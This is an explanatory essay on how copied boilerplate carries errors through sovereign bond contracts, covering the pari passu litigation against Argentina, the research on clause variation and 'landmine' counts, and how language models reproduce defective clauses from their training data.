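# How Copied Boilerplate Spreads Errors, and What It Implies for AI-Generated Text

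## How are contracts copied, and what counts as a copied error?

Boilerplate is standard contract wording that lawyers reuse from deal to deal with little or no change. Reuse saves a lot of work but also carries mistakes from one document into the next. A clause in Uruguay's bonds shows what such a mistake can look like. A sovereign bond is tradable government debt, and its contract lists "events of default", such as a payment thirty days late, that allow creditors to act. Under the terms that accompany Uruguay's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the offer document for some $400 million of bonds, holders of a quarter of a bond series may respond to a default by demanding immediate repayment of the whole series, which lawyers call acceleration. Holders of more than half may cancel that demand. This right is meant to let a majority negotiate a restructuring, in which creditors accept less money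 or later payment, without a minority wrecking the talks. But the majority may use it only after Uruguay has deposited every overdue payment with interest, and a state that could do that would rarely need a restructuring.

In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) contrast this clause with Italy's, under which more than half of the holders may annul the demand unconditionally. They criticize Uruguay's version for a later condition, that the default be "cured, remedied or waived", though they allow that a friendly court might read "waived" as letting the majority do the waiving. But the deposit condition, which their quotation omits, seems to make that reading useless when the default is a missed payment. The clause could still make sense if a state missed a payment through a technical mishap, paid a week later, and wanted the acceleration cancelled. Whether the wording is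 an error depends on what the parties wanted it for, which can't be determined from the text alone.

### Drafting from precedents

Lawyers rarely write a commercial contract from scratch. They start with a precedent, which in drafting means an earlier contract rather than a court decision, and change what the new deal requires. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2021) argue in *Investigating the Contract Production Process* that copying does more than save time. There are many ways to misstate how the parties intend to divide risk, and wording used in many deals has had more chances to reveal its defects than wording one lawyer composes alone. Once a whole market uses the same words, the parties also take them to mean the same thing. Bond markets have a further reason to resist departures from standard terms, because investors want to be able to resell bonds quickly and unusual terms make that harder.

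Scott and colleagues describe the usual steps in drafting a bond. The underwriters are the banks that buy the bonds from the state and resell them to investors; in Uruguay's 2026 issue they were Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Itaú BBA. Their lawyers send an unrevised standard document to the lawyers for the state, which is the issuer. The issuer's lawyers mark their changes, and the underwriters' lawyers review them. The investors have no lawyer of their own during drafting. The underwriters' lawyers come closest to filling that role, but the issuer often picks and pays them. After the sale, a trustee acts for the bondholders; in Uruguay's issue it was the Bank of New York Mellon. Because the procedure is built around marked changes, nobody in particular has the job of rereading the unchanged text.

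Senior lawyers told Choi and colleagues that large London firms have research departments that follow the case law and recommend changes to standard forms, and that the firms coordinate through industry committees. In New York, individual partners tend to work from their own earlier deals.

Software took over part of contract drafting long before language models could write. In June 2007 a senior law firm partner told Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott about a program on which the firm had spent heavily. A junior lawyer entered the type of bond, the type of issuer and the side the firm represented, and the program generated a standard contract. The job now took "three and a half minutes", the partner said, and "This is the future of contracting in these markets." The partner was explaining that nobody pays much attention to small details because a firm that did so could not stay competitive. Gulati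 and Scott took the title of their book, *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, from the remark. Chicago Reference describes the book as the product of more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and hundreds of interviews. This is one lawyer's account of one firm. In the arrangement it describes, whoever wrote the template did the drafting, perhaps years earlier, and the junior lawyer fills in the blanks.

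Later interviews support this. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) draws on more than 170 conversations with senior lawyers who work on mergers, sovereign bonds and leveraged loans, and suggests that many provisions are best understood as historical artifacts. Ken Adams, who writes about drafting and heads a business that develops contract templates, objects in Adams Drafting's *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* that the article gives forms too much credit. A form could in principle be the product of careful work, but in Adams's account most lawyers paste on faith from earlier contracts and templates of doubtful quality. The distinction has some bearing on errors because a form usually has an owner who can correct it once for everybody, while a passage pasted from an old deal has none.

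Some copying is more attentive. Buccola and Hoffman, in *Precedent Terms*, interviewed leading figures in the leveraged loan market and found that negotiators argue at length over what past deals contained. They argue about terms that matter but that nobody can price, and use earlier contracts to support their arguments as well as to supply text. People on both sides read those clauses. Negotiators don't argue this way over boilerplate in the strict sense, which is uniform across deals.

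### Slips, misplaced terms, deliberate changes and idle words

Odd wording gets into a contract for several reasons, and a reader of the finished document usually cannot tell which one applies.

The simplest kind of copied error is a slip. A cross-default clause lets bondholders act when the state defaults on some other debt. Drafters normally limit it to debts that resemble the bond, such as foreign-currency debt listed on an exchange. Some bonds lack this narrow definition, so the clause covers any of the state's "unsecured or public debt". Scott and colleagues give the example of a local firefighter whose salary goes unpaid because of a disciplinary dispute. Under the broader wording, that could trigger a default on billions of dollars of bonds, which neither the state nor most of its creditors would want.

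Other wording made sense in the kind of contract it was copied from. In a sovereign bond's negative pledge clause, the state promises that if it gives another lender collateral, it will secure the bondholders "equally and ratably". The phrase is useful in corporate debt because when a bankrupt company's assets are sold off, creditors of equal rank share the proceeds in proportion. But a state cannot go into liquidation, and foreign creditors cannot seize and sell assets inside its borders, so it is unclear what the promise would give bondholders. Many practitioners believe that lawyers copied the clause from corporate documents in the early 1990s, when they were drafting the modern sovereign bond. A term can also become obsolete in the kind of contract it was written for if the law or the market changes.

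Some changes are deliberate. States that borrow abroad normally waive their immunity from lawsuits. Zambia's 2017 bond does so as far as the laws of "such jurisdiction" permit, meaning the place where the creditor sues. Barbados's 2020 restructuring offer uses "applicable law" instead, which could include the law of Barbados, so the state might be able to legislate its own waiver away. Scott and colleagues class this as a change that favours the state, most likely made by experienced lawyers on its side. The lawyers they interviewed were less sure. One described such phrases as honest compromises that allowed a deal to close. Another did not believe that anyone would insert words to gain an advantage, though a state's lawyer might not "fight hard" to correct language that happens to help the client. For some of these clauses, the researchers cannot tell whether the wording was added deliberately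 or was a mistake that the state's lawyers were content to leave.

Finally, some copied wording has no legal effect. Many bonds state that the issuer may buy back its own bonds on the open market, which no law prevents anyway. Choi and colleagues use "encrustations" to mean the surplus phrases that build up as lawyers revise and tinker with a clause. Such wording is harmless as long as everyone ignores it, but a court is likely to assume that a clause has a purpose, and a party can then propose one. For example, a creditor could argue that the buyback clause must grant a right, so a state whose bonds lack the clause doesn't have that right.

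A copied error here is reused wording that defeats its own purpose or that neither party would knowingly choose. The missing definition becomes a copied error when a second bond repeats the omission, and the corporate promise is one when it is copied into a bond where it cannot work. A negotiated compromise is not an error in the original deal, but it becomes one when a later drafter copies it into a deal that doesn't need it. The lawyer who defended the compromises worried that this sometimes happens. Words that have no effect do not count as errors until they start to cause trouble.

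### The leverage test

Because it is hard to establish what drafters intended, Scott and colleagues use a test that doesn't depend on intent. They call aberrant wording a landmine if at least one party has used it to demand a better price in a later negotiation. They followed restructuring talks for about a decade, including those over Greece, Ukraine, Zambia and Sri Lanka, and found seventeen kinds of wording that met the test. They then sent the list to thirty-one leading sovereign debt lawyers and asked whether they agreed. A handful objected to the label because, in their view, the wording reflected deliberate choices.

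This test has the advantage of not depending on a scholar's taste in drafting, since somebody with money at stake thought the wording worth arguing over. But it can find only errors that have already surfaced. Nobody has much reason to search the bonds of a state that keeps paying, so a flaw in them may go unnoticed for as long as the state stays solvent. Scott and colleagues therefore treat their count of seventeen as a minimum, and the lawyers they interviewed volunteered enough further examples to bring the total above forty. One of the three researchers also sometimes helped bring the landmines to light, so the count partly reflects where the researchers and their contacts were looking.

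Leverage is also a limited test for errors because it is evidence of harm but weak evidence of a mistake. A phrase that a skilled lawyer deliberately inserted for the state gives its user leverage just as a mistake does. To tell the two apart, the researchers need other evidence, mainly whom the wording helps and whether that party had a lawyer present when the contract was written. Creditors who buy distressed bonds in order to sue had no lawyer present, so wording that helps only them is probably accidental.

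### How a language model drafts

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. In training, the program assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage, then adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. This step doesn't check whether a clause works, so a defective clause that appears in a thousand contracts supplies a thousand training examples. Developers then train the model further on graded answers, which could favour the sound version of a clause if the graders know which version is sound.

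When a lawyer simply asks for a clause, the model composes it from patterns it learned in training. The result can mislead because it looks polished and complete, which is the starting observation of *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), an evaluation of four widely used models on 22 types of clause. A privacy clause may read well but fail to separate the duties of the company that controls personal data from those of the company that processes it.

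With retrieval, software searches a chosen library and gives the model the relevant documents along with the request. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that finds comparable clauses in a company's old contracts, flags problematic clauses and proposes revisions. Experts decide the edge cases and the highest-stakes clauses. The lawyer can also give the model a template. *In With the Old* (2026) tests whether a model can compare a user's text with a form's requirements, identify what is missing, ask the user for it and add it to the text. This approach is the most similar to the program that the law partner described in 2007.

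An inherited flaw can therefore come from the training data, the library or the template, and a different person could remove it in each case. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, credits retrieval and fine-tuning (further training on documents from one field) with more accurate and consistent legal drafting. But drafting that is consistent with a firm's precedents also repeats their mistakes.

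A model can also repeat its sources almost word for word. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, examined the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and are small by present standards. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, continued with the next 32 exactly. They call this recitation when the training data held at least six duplicates of the passage, and the prose that the models recited was largely web boilerplate, liturgy, and software licences or other legalese. In reconstruction, the model has learned a pattern and fills it in, so it can reproduce a passage perfectly without having seen it before. Prashanth and colleagues measured this only for repeated phrases and rising number sequences, so their figures do not extend to contract clauses. The remaining memorised passages, which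 were neither much duplicated nor predictable from such patterns, also included a good deal of legal text. They conjecture that the models had stored small differences between near-identical versions. This last group made up 4.49% of memorised passages in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest, which suggests that a model can also memorise a rare variant of a standard clause.

An even looser form of copying reuses a sentence's grammatical structure. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) compares sequences of parts of speech instead of words. In its examples, the open model OLMo-7B continues passages from its training data by keeping the original structure but substituting synonyms or different numbers.

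Uruguay's lawyers revised the clause on cancelling an acceleration but copied its deposit condition word for word. The 2006 prospectus required two-thirds of the holders to cancel an acceleration, and every other default had to be "remedied". The 2018 prospectus required more than half of the holders, and other defaults could be "cured, remedied or waived". The deposit condition is identical in both prospectuses and in the 2026 terms, so anyone who searches for the sentence will find it. A model that had learned the condition as a pattern could word it differently each time, and the same search would miss it.

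## What happened when a court enforced a clause that few understood?

The best-documented case of copied wording causing serious trouble is the pari passu clause, a promise that a bond ranks equally with the issuer's other debts of the same kind. Like the corporate phrase in the negative pledge, it has a clear use only where a borrower can be liquidated, and nobody can say with confidence what rights it gives a state's bondholders. Leading practitioners had acknowledged this in print by the mid-1990s, but lawyers kept including the clause. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, found it in 99.6% of the unsecured sovereign bonds they collected from 2000 onwards.

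### Where the clause came from

The researchers interviewed more than 200 sovereign debt lawyers about why the clause had stayed the same after a court in Brussels read it in a way that most of them thought wrong. They expected roughly two dozen of the most senior lawyers to talk about current deals, but nearly all of that group told stories about the clause's origin. Weidemaier and colleagues checked five such stories against more than 1,300 bond contracts and disclosure documents from 1823 to 2010.

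Of the 30 unsecured sovereign bonds from the 1960s in the collection, 28 already had this clause, and several of the law firms that worked on 1960s bonds also handled the deals made when states returned to the bond market around 1990. This contradicts the popular story that drafters of the later deals had no sovereign model to hand and unthinkingly copied the clause, like the negative pledge, from company bonds. The clause also predates the losses of the 1980s, so it can't have originated with small banks that were angry at those losses and demanded it as protection.

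Other lawyers traced the clause to the age of gunboat diplomacy, when a foreign power might take over a country's customs revenue and pay creditors by rank. But the clause was missing from the bonds of Cuba, Panama and Costa Rica, where such a takeover was a real prospect, and it did appear in bonds of the United Kingdom, which faced no such threat. The most common explanation was that the clause stopped states from earmarking particular revenues for favoured lenders. If so, it should have appeared alongside the negative pledge in old unsecured bonds, but only one bond from before the Second World War had both.

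The account that held up best came from Lee Buchheit, a veteran sovereign debt lawyer, and his colleague Jeremiah Pam. They argued that the clause began in secured loans, where it ensured that lenders who joined at different dates shared the collateral equally, and that it moved into unsecured loans in the early 1970s to guard against local laws such as a Philippine rule that could give priority to notarised debts. Most of the early examples come from secured loans, but the clause also appears in unsecured bonds of the Cape of Good Hope from 1899. The oldest example that Weidemaier and colleagues found was in Bolivian bonds of 1871, but The Faculty Lounge's *Chabot and Gulati on Pari Passu* (2014) reports that four law students at Duke University may have found the first sovereign use.

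When the researchers called lawyers about their discovery, none asked for a copy of the old bonds. But plaintiffs, defendants and outside parties all cited the paper in their briefs to the New York appeals court, according to a review in Jotwell.

The collection also shows that the clause kept changing. Until the 1980s, nearly every version mentioned only rank. From the 1990s, a growing number also mentioned payment, which suited creditors who might want to refuse a restructuring. Weidemaier and colleagues concluded from these edits that sovereign debt lawyers were not copying blindly, even though the lawyers described themselves that way. The researchers knew of one state that had asked its lawyers why its clause contained the riskier wording. The lawyers replied in a memorandum that several highly rated issuers used it, perhaps to assure investors that default was unlikely. The memorandum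 is some evidence that the change had a purpose, but the lawyers wrote it after the fact, and an edit can just as well be tinkering. Two of the three researchers, Scott and Gulati, later argued that tinkering was the better explanation.

### The rulings against Peru and Argentina

Elliott Associates, an investment fund, was a holdout creditor of Peru, which means it refused a restructuring and sued for full payment. It won a judgment of about $55.7 million in New York. But a judgment against a state is worth little unless the creditor can find property to seize, and states in default rarely keep valuable property where creditors can seize it. In 2000, Elliott argued before a court in Brussels that, under the pari passu clause, Peru could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring without also paying Elliott a share. The court granted a restraining order without hearing Peru's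 side. Peru now risked defaulting on its restructured debt, so it settled, and Elliott made a large return on debt it had bought at a steep discount.

Sovereign debt lawyers were alarmed, but they left the clause alone and changed the voting rules instead. Bonds under New York law had required every creditor to consent before a state could alter the payment terms. New collective action clauses let a large majority, such as 75%, bind the rest. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, note that the market made this complicated change in about two and a half years, while fixing the pari passu clause would have required only deleting or explaining a few lines. They suggest that lawyers understood voting but not pari passu. They admit that the two clauses serve different purposes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

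The larger fight was over Argentina, which defaulted in 2001 with about $80 billion outstanding, according to the National Law Review. In 2005 it offered creditors new bonds worth 25 to 29 cents per dollar of old debt (Cadwalader, *U.S. Second Circuit Requires Argentina to Pay Defaulted Sovereign Debt*, 2012), and it made another offer in 2010. It also passed the Lock Law, which barred payments to creditors who had refused. One of them, NML Capital, a fund affiliated with Elliott, sued in New York alongside other holders.

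The clause in their bonds had two sentences. The first provided that the bonds would rank pari passu among themselves. The second provided that Argentina's payment obligations under them would rank at least equally with its other foreign debt. According to FindLaw's *2nd Circuit*, the appeals court held that the first sentence barred Argentina from issuing debt that legally outranked the bonds, and the second barred it from paying other bonds while leaving these unpaid.

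Thomas Griesa, the trial judge, ruled in December 2011 that Argentina had broken the clause. In February 2012 he ordered it to make a "ratable payment" to the plaintiffs whenever it paid the creditors who had accepted the exchange. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the order in October 2012 but asked him to explain the payment formula.

In *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), the Second Circuit approved a requirement that Argentina pay the exchange creditors and the plaintiffs the same percentage of what each group was due at that moment. The exchange creditors were due an instalment of interest, while the plaintiffs were due their entire debt because the 1994 agreement behind their bonds made it all payable upon default. So if Argentina paid the exchange creditors one instalment in full, it also had to pay the plaintiffs in full, which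 came to roughly $1.33 billion. The judges saw nothing unfair in this, since each group would get what its own contract promised.

The order also meant that NML did not have to find and seize Argentine property, which had made earlier judgments hard to collect. Under the federal rules, an injunction also covers anyone who knowingly helps the losing party evade it. Here that meant the trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, and the clearing systems that pass payments on to bondholders. Argentina's lawyer told the judges that the country "would not voluntarily obey", but if it refused to pay NML, it could not lawfully pay anyone else through those channels. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014, Argentina defaulted on its exchange bonds the following month, and a new government settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

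### Four wordings and what each would require

In *Variation in Boilerplate*, Choi and colleagues sort the clauses in use into four types. The oldest, "rank equally", states only that the bonds rank pari passu with the state's other foreign debt. "Rank equally in payment" adds a phrase such as "in right of payment", and the researchers place Argentina's clause here. "Pay equally" promises payment in proportion, as in Italy's 2010 bonds, which provided that the treasury would pay the amounts due "equally and ratably". The "mandatory law" type adds to any of these wordings an exception for debts that the law gives priority. In a 2007 Ukrainian bond, the exception covered obligations preferred by "mandatory provisions of applicable law".

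An example shows how much depends on these phrases. Suppose a state has $100 million of old bonds outstanding and cannot pay. Holders of $80 million accept new bonds with a face value of $24 million and interest of 5%, or $1.2 million a year. Holders of the other $20 million refuse. Their full principal has become due early, and overdue interest has raised their claim to $30 million. The state now wants to pay the first year's interest on the new bonds.

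| Wording in the old bonds | What the state must pay the holdouts if it pays the $1.2 million in full |
|---|---|
| Rank equally | Nothing, so long as it has not lowered the legal rank of the old bonds |
| Rank equally in payment | Nothing on Argentina's reading; $30 million on NML's |
| Pay equally | $30 million |
| Subject to mandatory law | Nothing, if a local law forbids the payment; otherwise it depends on the wording that the exception qualifies |

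Where the clause requires nothing, the holdouts can still sue for their $30 million, but that leaves them in Elliott's original position, with a judgment and nothing to seize.

If the state has only $1.2 million to spend, the court's formula requires it to pay each group about 3.8% of what is due. The holdouts get $1.15 million and the consenting creditors about $46,000, so the state defaults on its new bonds too. If it finds the full sum, the holdouts collect $30 million on bonds with a face value of $20 million, while the creditors who cooperated have given up $56 million of their bonds' face value. Creditors who expect this have little reason to cooperate. The Second Circuit thought this danger was remote because Argentina was an unusually stubborn debtor and most newer bonds had collective action clauses. Greece had such clauses, but holdouts still bought enough of some of its bonds to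 block the vote.

### Did the different wordings mean anything?

New York courts generally assume that parties who choose different words mean different things. *Variation in Boilerplate* calls this assumption "rational design". Under the opposing idea, "random mutation", lawyers who don't know what a clause is for make small changes to its wording, clients have no reason to check the changes, and later drafters copy them. The New York rulings made it possible to test the two ideas, because the courts gave great weight to the word "payment" and everybody in the market heard about the rulings.

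Under rational design, a state with "rank equally in payment" had chosen a medium level of holdout risk, between "rank equally" and "pay equally". Once court rulings made that wording high-risk, the state should have redrafted it to restore the medium risk, for instance by promising ratable payment only if the state behaved opportunistically. States with the other three wordings had no reason to change anything. Under random mutation, no one preferred any of the variants. Lawyers would hesitate for a long time because a change might cast doubt on the state's older bonds. Then the whole market would move to a single wording.

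The researchers collected 691 bond offerings by 90 states from June 2011 to December 2016, all governed by foreign law. They left out bonds governed by a state's own law because the state can later change that law. For each offering, they recorded whether the state had changed the clause since its last bond before the study began. They separately recorded changes to the surrounding documents, such as a warning to investors about the New York rulings or a statement that the clause gave nobody a right to ratable payment.

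Few issuers changed their core wording in the almost three years between Griesa's first ruling and October 2014. Three of the 21 that began with "rank equally in payment" did so, as did one of the two that began with "pay equally", but none of the other 35 did. The wording that had led to the issuer's loss in court even became more common for a while, rising from 33 of 133 offerings in 2012 to 45 of 131 in 2013.

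Some states put explanations next to the clause instead. Five of the 21 with "rank equally in payment" warned investors about the risk, and four stated what they understood the clause to mean. A few states with the other wordings did the same, although the rulings hadn't addressed their clauses. States that had recently defaulted and states in Latin America were quicker to act. The estimates are shaky, since at most 14 issuers had made any change by then. In one version of the model, states that hired one of the busiest law firms were about six times as likely to make an explanatory change at any given time, but that effect became statistically insignificant when the researchers accounted for whether a state was in Latin America.

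In October 2014, leading New York and London lawyers met at Columbia Law School to discuss why the clause had not changed. That month, government debt managers attended sessions on reform at the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, and a small group of elite New York lawyers met at the New York Federal Reserve to agree on a plan. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, had published a standard clause in August, and the IMF recommended revision in October. Both organizations and the US Treasury were trying to bring the market back to "rank equally".

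Much of the market followed. Lithuania changed its clause later that month, and Mexico, which later made a slip in this same clause, changed its own in November. Of the 22 issuers in the later period that had started with "rank equally in payment", ten changed the core wording. Twelve of the 21 that had started with a mandatory law exception dropped it.

| Wording | June 2011 to September 2014 (426 offerings) | October 2014 to December 2016 (265 offerings) | 2016 alone (121 offerings) |
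|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equally | 21.4% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Rank equally in payment | 30.5% | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Pay equally | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Subject to mandatory law | 46.7% | 26.4% | 21.5% |

The figures don't show how much the meetings contributed. The Supreme Court had ended any hope in June that a higher court would correct the ruling, ICMA's text was available from August, and the IMF's recommendation came in the same month as the meetings. Two of the three researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to study why nothing was changing, and they acknowledge that it may have helped cause the change.

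The states that dropped the mandatory law exception are the best evidence for random mutation. The rulings had not affected that exception, which protected states against holdouts better than any other wording in use. A state that had chosen it for that reason is unlikely to have dropped it because a court interpreted another state's clause.

The researchers also considered whether the IMF had pressed states to change their clauses. The IMF published reports on which countries had switched, and it worried that holdouts might interfere with repayment of its own loans. But an IMF with that worry should have welcomed the mandatory law exception. Also, 22 of the 24 states that moved to a safer or more standard core wording took at least one further step against holdout claims, such as limiting the clause to "external indebtedness". The researchers regard these steps as voluntary because the IMF's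 progress reports did not track them. This seems less convincing, because a state that adopted a whole model clause would have taken on its scope and disclaimers along with the core wording, whether or not it had thought about them. And if the IMF wanted a uniform market, it would have been happy to see the mandatory law exception go, a possibility the researchers themselves mention.

### The case for deliberate variation

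Kahan and Leshem (2022), in *Sovereign Debt and Moral Hazard*, argue that the variants serve a purpose. A state that can shed its debts easily is tempted to borrow too much, or to default when it could pay. Economists call this moral hazard. A clause that strengthens holdouts reduces the temptation by making default more painful, but it also makes restructuring slower and more wasteful for a state that cannot pay. The parties can vary the clause to balance these effects. On this view, a vague clause can be useful because creditors and the state don't know exactly how strong the holdouts will be.

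The memorandum about highly rated issuers fits this theory, as does the spread of payment language in the 1990s, after a decade of defaults. But in interviews, practitioners commonly told Gulati, Scott and Choi that the variations were largely meaningless and that all the clauses expressed the same intent. One of the three concedes in Credit Slips' *Variation in Boilerplate* that what lawyers tell academics may be "cheap talk".

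The theory is harder to reconcile with the behaviour of newcomers. States that had issued no bonds in the previous five years, among them Mongolia, Ethiopia and Rwanda, most needed to reassure lenders, so they should have chosen the wordings that were toughest on the borrower. Before October 2014 they used "rank equally in payment" in 13.5% of their offerings, against 32.9% for established issuers. Afterwards the two groups were almost identical, with "rank equally" in 58% of offerings for each. The newcomers had no old bonds whose meaning a new clause might put in doubt, which would explain why they could start with the safer wording.

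But the later convergence is weaker evidence against Kahan and Leshem than it first appears. If "rank equally in payment" was attractive because nobody knew how a court would read it, the rulings removed that uncertainty, and redrafting could not easily restore it. States might then have settled for the standard clause as second best. Clauses also varied in whether they compared the bond only with the state's foreign bonds or with all its "obligations", which might include pensions and salaries. Few lawyers would dispute that those words differ in meaning, yet issuers abandoned these variations too after October 2014. *Variation in Boilerplate* offers this as a sign that the problem extends beyond the word "payment". It also shows that issuers seeking uniformity will discard meaningful differences, so a variant's disappearance doesn't prove that it never had a meaning.

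The courts' reasons complicate the test further. The Second Circuit wrote in 2013 that "the particular language" of the clause "dictated a certain result", and that borrowers and lenders were free to write something else. In the same opinion, it blamed Argentina's "extraordinary behavior" and denied that a state breaks the clause every time it pays one creditor and not another. In December 2016, in a later case called *White Hawthorne*, Griesa explained that his order had rested on Argentina's treatment of its creditors and the court as well as on the wording. The researchers end their data on the day of that decision because it reduced the reason to change the clause. The decision also makes the earlier delay look less careless, since a state that did not intend to behave like Argentina might reasonably have thought that the ruling would never apply to it.

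### Is a "black hole" a useful category?

In *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) generalize from the case to argue that lawyers can repeat a clause for so long, with no court or industry body confirming what it means, that its meaning is lost for good. They call the result a contractual black hole. Small variations then appear and survive because nobody reads the clause for its meaning, until a litigant persuades a court that one of them matters. Douglas Baird has compared the pari passu clause to a skeuomorph, a design feature kept from an older object in which it had a function. If Choi, Gulati and Scott are right, judges would have to stop inferring the parties' intentions from small differences in such clauses.

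Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, doubts that a judge could tell which clauses are "black holes", meaning clauses that have lost their meaning through repeated copying. Many other clauses look equally empty for ordinary reasons. Where contracts send disputes to private arbitration, few published decisions explain the terms. In markets that run on trust, a party who proposes to clarify a clause may seem to be preparing for a dispute, so nobody proposes it. Parties also sometimes leave a term vague on purpose, because they think the problem unlikely or expect to be in a stronger position when it arises. A special rule for black holes would also apply to all of these clauses, and litigants would spend money arguing over which kind they had.

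Bernstein also questions whether one clause in one market can justify changing the law. Other industries have found ways to revise their standard forms and have tended to get faster at it. At the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body, arbitrators who find a rule unclear apply it as written, report the problem in a published opinion, and ask the rules committee to consider a revision. Bernstein suggests that the Second Circuit's approach of enforcing the words and inviting market participants to write better ones may be a passable answer.

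The market eventually accepted that invitation, but only for new bonds. A holdout could still rely on the word "payment" in bonds that states had already sold with the old wording.

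## How common are errors in sovereign bonds, and do they disappear?

To find out whether the pari passu clause was an isolated case, Scott and colleagues searched 100 randomly selected sovereign bonds from 2020 to mid-2022 for the seventeen landmines they had collected. Every bond contained at least one, and the average was nine. English law governed 54 of the bonds and New York law governed 41. State-related bodies issued ten of the bonds, with a guarantee from the state. For comparison, the researchers selected another 75 bonds from 1990 to 1995, when the modern market was starting.

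The headline figures depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. They treat every pari passu clause as a landmine, even the version the industry repaired in 2014, because that version rules out only a claim to proportional payment, and a holdout who was paid nothing might still sue under it. Nearly every sovereign bond has a pari passu clause, so nearly every bond has at least one landmine by this count. Four other wordings each appear in at least 85% of the recent bonds, and together with the pari passu clause they account for about half of the average of nine landmines per bond.

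The researchers divided the typical bond contract into sixteen sections and found that six of them contained a landmine in more than 80% of the bonds. They take this as a sign that the problem goes beyond one neglected part of the contract. But five of those six sections are the ones that contain the same five near-universal wordings.

The researchers also did not apply their test for inclusion strictly. A wording is supposed to qualify only if somebody has used it as leverage in a negotiation, but they write that the threat involving the mandatory law exception "has not yet been used", only raised as a possibility. In *Contractual Howlers*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2023) say instead that they arrived at the seventeen by asking legal experts which clauses might unexpectedly cause serious problems.

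### The wordings and their frequencies

Scott and colleagues sort the wordings into four classes by how they think each entered the contracts. Three of the wordings are "historical holdovers" from the documents that lawyers based the modern bond on: the pari passu clause, the negative pledge's promise to secure bondholders "equally and ratably", and the needless permission for a state to buy back its own bonds.

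Eight are changes that favour the state, which the researchers call "subversive accretions". The one that spread most began as the usual rule that lets the trustee agree to minor amendments without a vote, for instance to "correct a manifest error". In a 2012 Zambian bond, the state and its paying agent can make these amendments themselves, along with any other change that is "in the sole opinion of the Issuer, not materially prejudicial" to the bondholders. Read literally, this would allow the state to cut the interest rate and declare the cut harmless.

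Other changes are easier to miss. Payments on a bond are normally subject to tax and other laws "in the place of payment", such as London or Luxembourg. Some bonds lack those five words, so the state could argue that payments are subject to laws it passes itself. Argentina's 2017 bonds give holders two years to claim overdue interest and five to claim principal, "or a shorter period if provided by Argentine law". Cyprus waives its immunity except for property "necessary for the proper functioning" of the state, and a debtor could claim that this covers almost anything it owns abroad. A Panamanian prospectus from 2005 applies New York law but leaves "authorization and execution" of the debt to Panamanian law, which might therefore decide whether the debt was valid. Sri Lanka's 2019 bond allows lawsuits in Manhattan and in Sri Lanka, so a friendly creditor could sue in Sri Lanka and use local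 class action rules to bind the others. The last two of the eight changes are the mandatory law exception and the immunity waiver that depends on "applicable law".

The three "periodic errors" are mistakes that can hurt the state. Each is a failure to include the same definition, in the cross-default clause, the pari passu clause or the negative pledge. Without the definition in the cross-default clause, a firefighter's unpaid salary could trigger a cross-default.

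The remaining three, "innovation errors", arose with collective action clauses. One is the condition, seen in Uruguay's bonds, that a default must be cured before a majority can cancel an acceleration. Another is in a newer collective action clause, introduced around 2014, that lets a state pool several series of bonds in one vote and leave out a series in which holdouts have gathered. Cooperative creditors feared that the state would then pay those holdouts in full, so the clause requires the state to disclose its plans for them before the vote. But the contracts generally let a simple majority change that requirement. The third is a contradiction in Mexico's 2021 terms, which state that New York law "will always" govern votes and amendments but also let a large majority change the governing law.

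| Class | Wording | 1990–95 (75 bonds) | 2020–22 (100 bonds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdover | Pari passu clause of any kind | 98.7% | 100% |
| Holdover | Permission to buy back bonds | 72.0% | 88% |
| Holdover | Negative pledge, "equally and ratably" | 76.0% | 85% |
| Favours the state | Issuer decides on "manifest error" | 20.0% | 67% |
| Favours the state | Harsh or changeable time limit on claims | 32.0% | 57% |
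| Favours the state | Immunity kept for essential property | 28.0% | 55% |
| Favours the state | Lawsuits possible in the state's own courts | 46.7% | 49% |
| Favours the state | Immunity waiver subject to "applicable law" | 30.7% | 39% |
| Favours the state | Local law governs authorization | 8.0% | 34% |
| Favours the state | Payments subject to unspecified fiscal laws | 29.3% | 23% |
| Favours the state | Pari passu subject to mandatory law | 12.0% | 22% |
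| Slip | Over-broad pari passu clause | 48.0% | 42% |
| Slip | Over-broad cross-default clause | 26.0% | 11% |
| Slip | Over-broad negative pledge | 30.7% | 3% |
| Fault in a new clause | Disclosure duty that a simple majority can change | – | 99% |
| Fault in a new clause | No cancelling of an acceleration without a cure | – | 86% |

### Do the errors accumulate?

The researchers conclude that contracts tend to gain landmines over time. Their figures support this for the total but not for every class. Of the fourteen wordings with figures for both periods, the average bond contained about 5.6 in the early 1990s and 6.8 in the recent sample. Wordings that favour the state rose from about 2.1 to 3.5 per bond, while slips that hurt it fell from about one per bond to one for every two bonds. The two common faults in new clauses add nearly two more per bond to the recent total.

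Most of the growth therefore comes from changes that the researchers believe were largely deliberate, and from clauses that the market adopted later. A reader who counts only the slips and the faults in new clauses gets two or three per bond instead of nine. That is still a lot for contracts that can involve a billion dollars, but it doesn't show a steady build-up of mistakes.

The trends are rough. The two samples contain different states, and bonds under English law have more of the wordings that favour the state, so a change in who borrowed or under which law could account for part of any rise or fall. A state's bonds also share copied wording, but the significance tests treat them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Even by those tests, the drop in over-broad pari passu clauses from 48% to 42% could easily be due to chance.

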